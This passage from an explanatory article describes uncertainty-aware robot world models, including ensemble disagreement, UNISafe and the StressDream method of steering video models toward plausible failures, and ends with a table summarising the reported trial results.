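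In one recorded example, disagreement within the model's ensemble rose with the model's prediction error. But the ensemble shares layers and averages rollouts, both of which Singh blamed for making disagreement too small. This may be one reason a usable λ has to be found by testing.

### Searching for plausible failures

A robot can also fail in a familiar situation because the outcome is uncertain. Dropping an open bag from a height may or may not spill its contents, and if the model has seen both results, this uncertainty doesn't come from a lack of data. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with video world models, which turn random noise into a predicted video. The method adjusts the noise until the video shows a failure described in words, such as spilled coffee beans. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, judges whether the failure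 occurs.

The search could easily produce nonsense, so StressDream also keeps the noise similar to the random samples used in training. It penalizes noise that is unusually close to or far from the center of the bell curve, or that contains patterns random noise would lack.

For robot manipulation, the method raised the share of actual failures that appeared in the videos from 54% to 94%. The test set contained 100 failed attempts and no successes, so the test didn't measure false alarms. The researchers then retrained a robot policy, giving one-tenth of the usual weight to demonstrations that failed in the steered video. They report that success rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task.

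StressDream acts during training and doesn't penalize unfamiliar states. Current video models take several minutes to produce each prediction, which is far too slow for a planner that must act several times a second. StressDream also can't reveal failures that the model has never learned to represent. For example, a driving model trained without collisions could not produce convincing ones even with steering. UNISafe's disagreement signal might still detect such a gap, while StressDream can expose a bad outcome that all the ensemble members represent as possible.

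### What the trials measured

Each row compares a robot using the uncertainty method with the corresponding robot without it, except in the UNISafe rows, where the baseline is a filter for known hazards.

| Trial | Unfamiliar states entered | Failures | Task completion | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, planning penalty | Not measured | Substantially fewer crashes | Slower flight | Five networks for real-time use |
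| Small car, planning penalty | Not measured | 13% fewer fast crashes | Similar | Five networks for real-time use |
| Simulated off-road vehicle, soft and hard costs | Not measured | Lower peak roll rate, 1.56 against 2.46 | Not measured | One update every 0.1 seconds |
| Simulated blocks, UNISafe | Indirect: model loss 43.1 against 60.2 | 20% against 30% | 72% against 68% | Under 0.1 seconds per step |
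| Jenga, UNISafe | Indirect: model loss 28.5 against 33.3 | 8% against 82% | Not measured | Under 0.1 seconds per step |
| Legged robots, training penalty | Not measured | Not counted | Walked with λ = 1, stood still or barely moved with λ = 2 | About an hour to train the world model |
| Robot arm, StressDream in training | Not measured | Not reported separately | 71% against 39% | Minutes per predicted video |

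As in the simulator tests, the main gap is in the second column. Laboratories already record where their robots go, so they too could fill this gap by measuring how far each visited state is from the training data.
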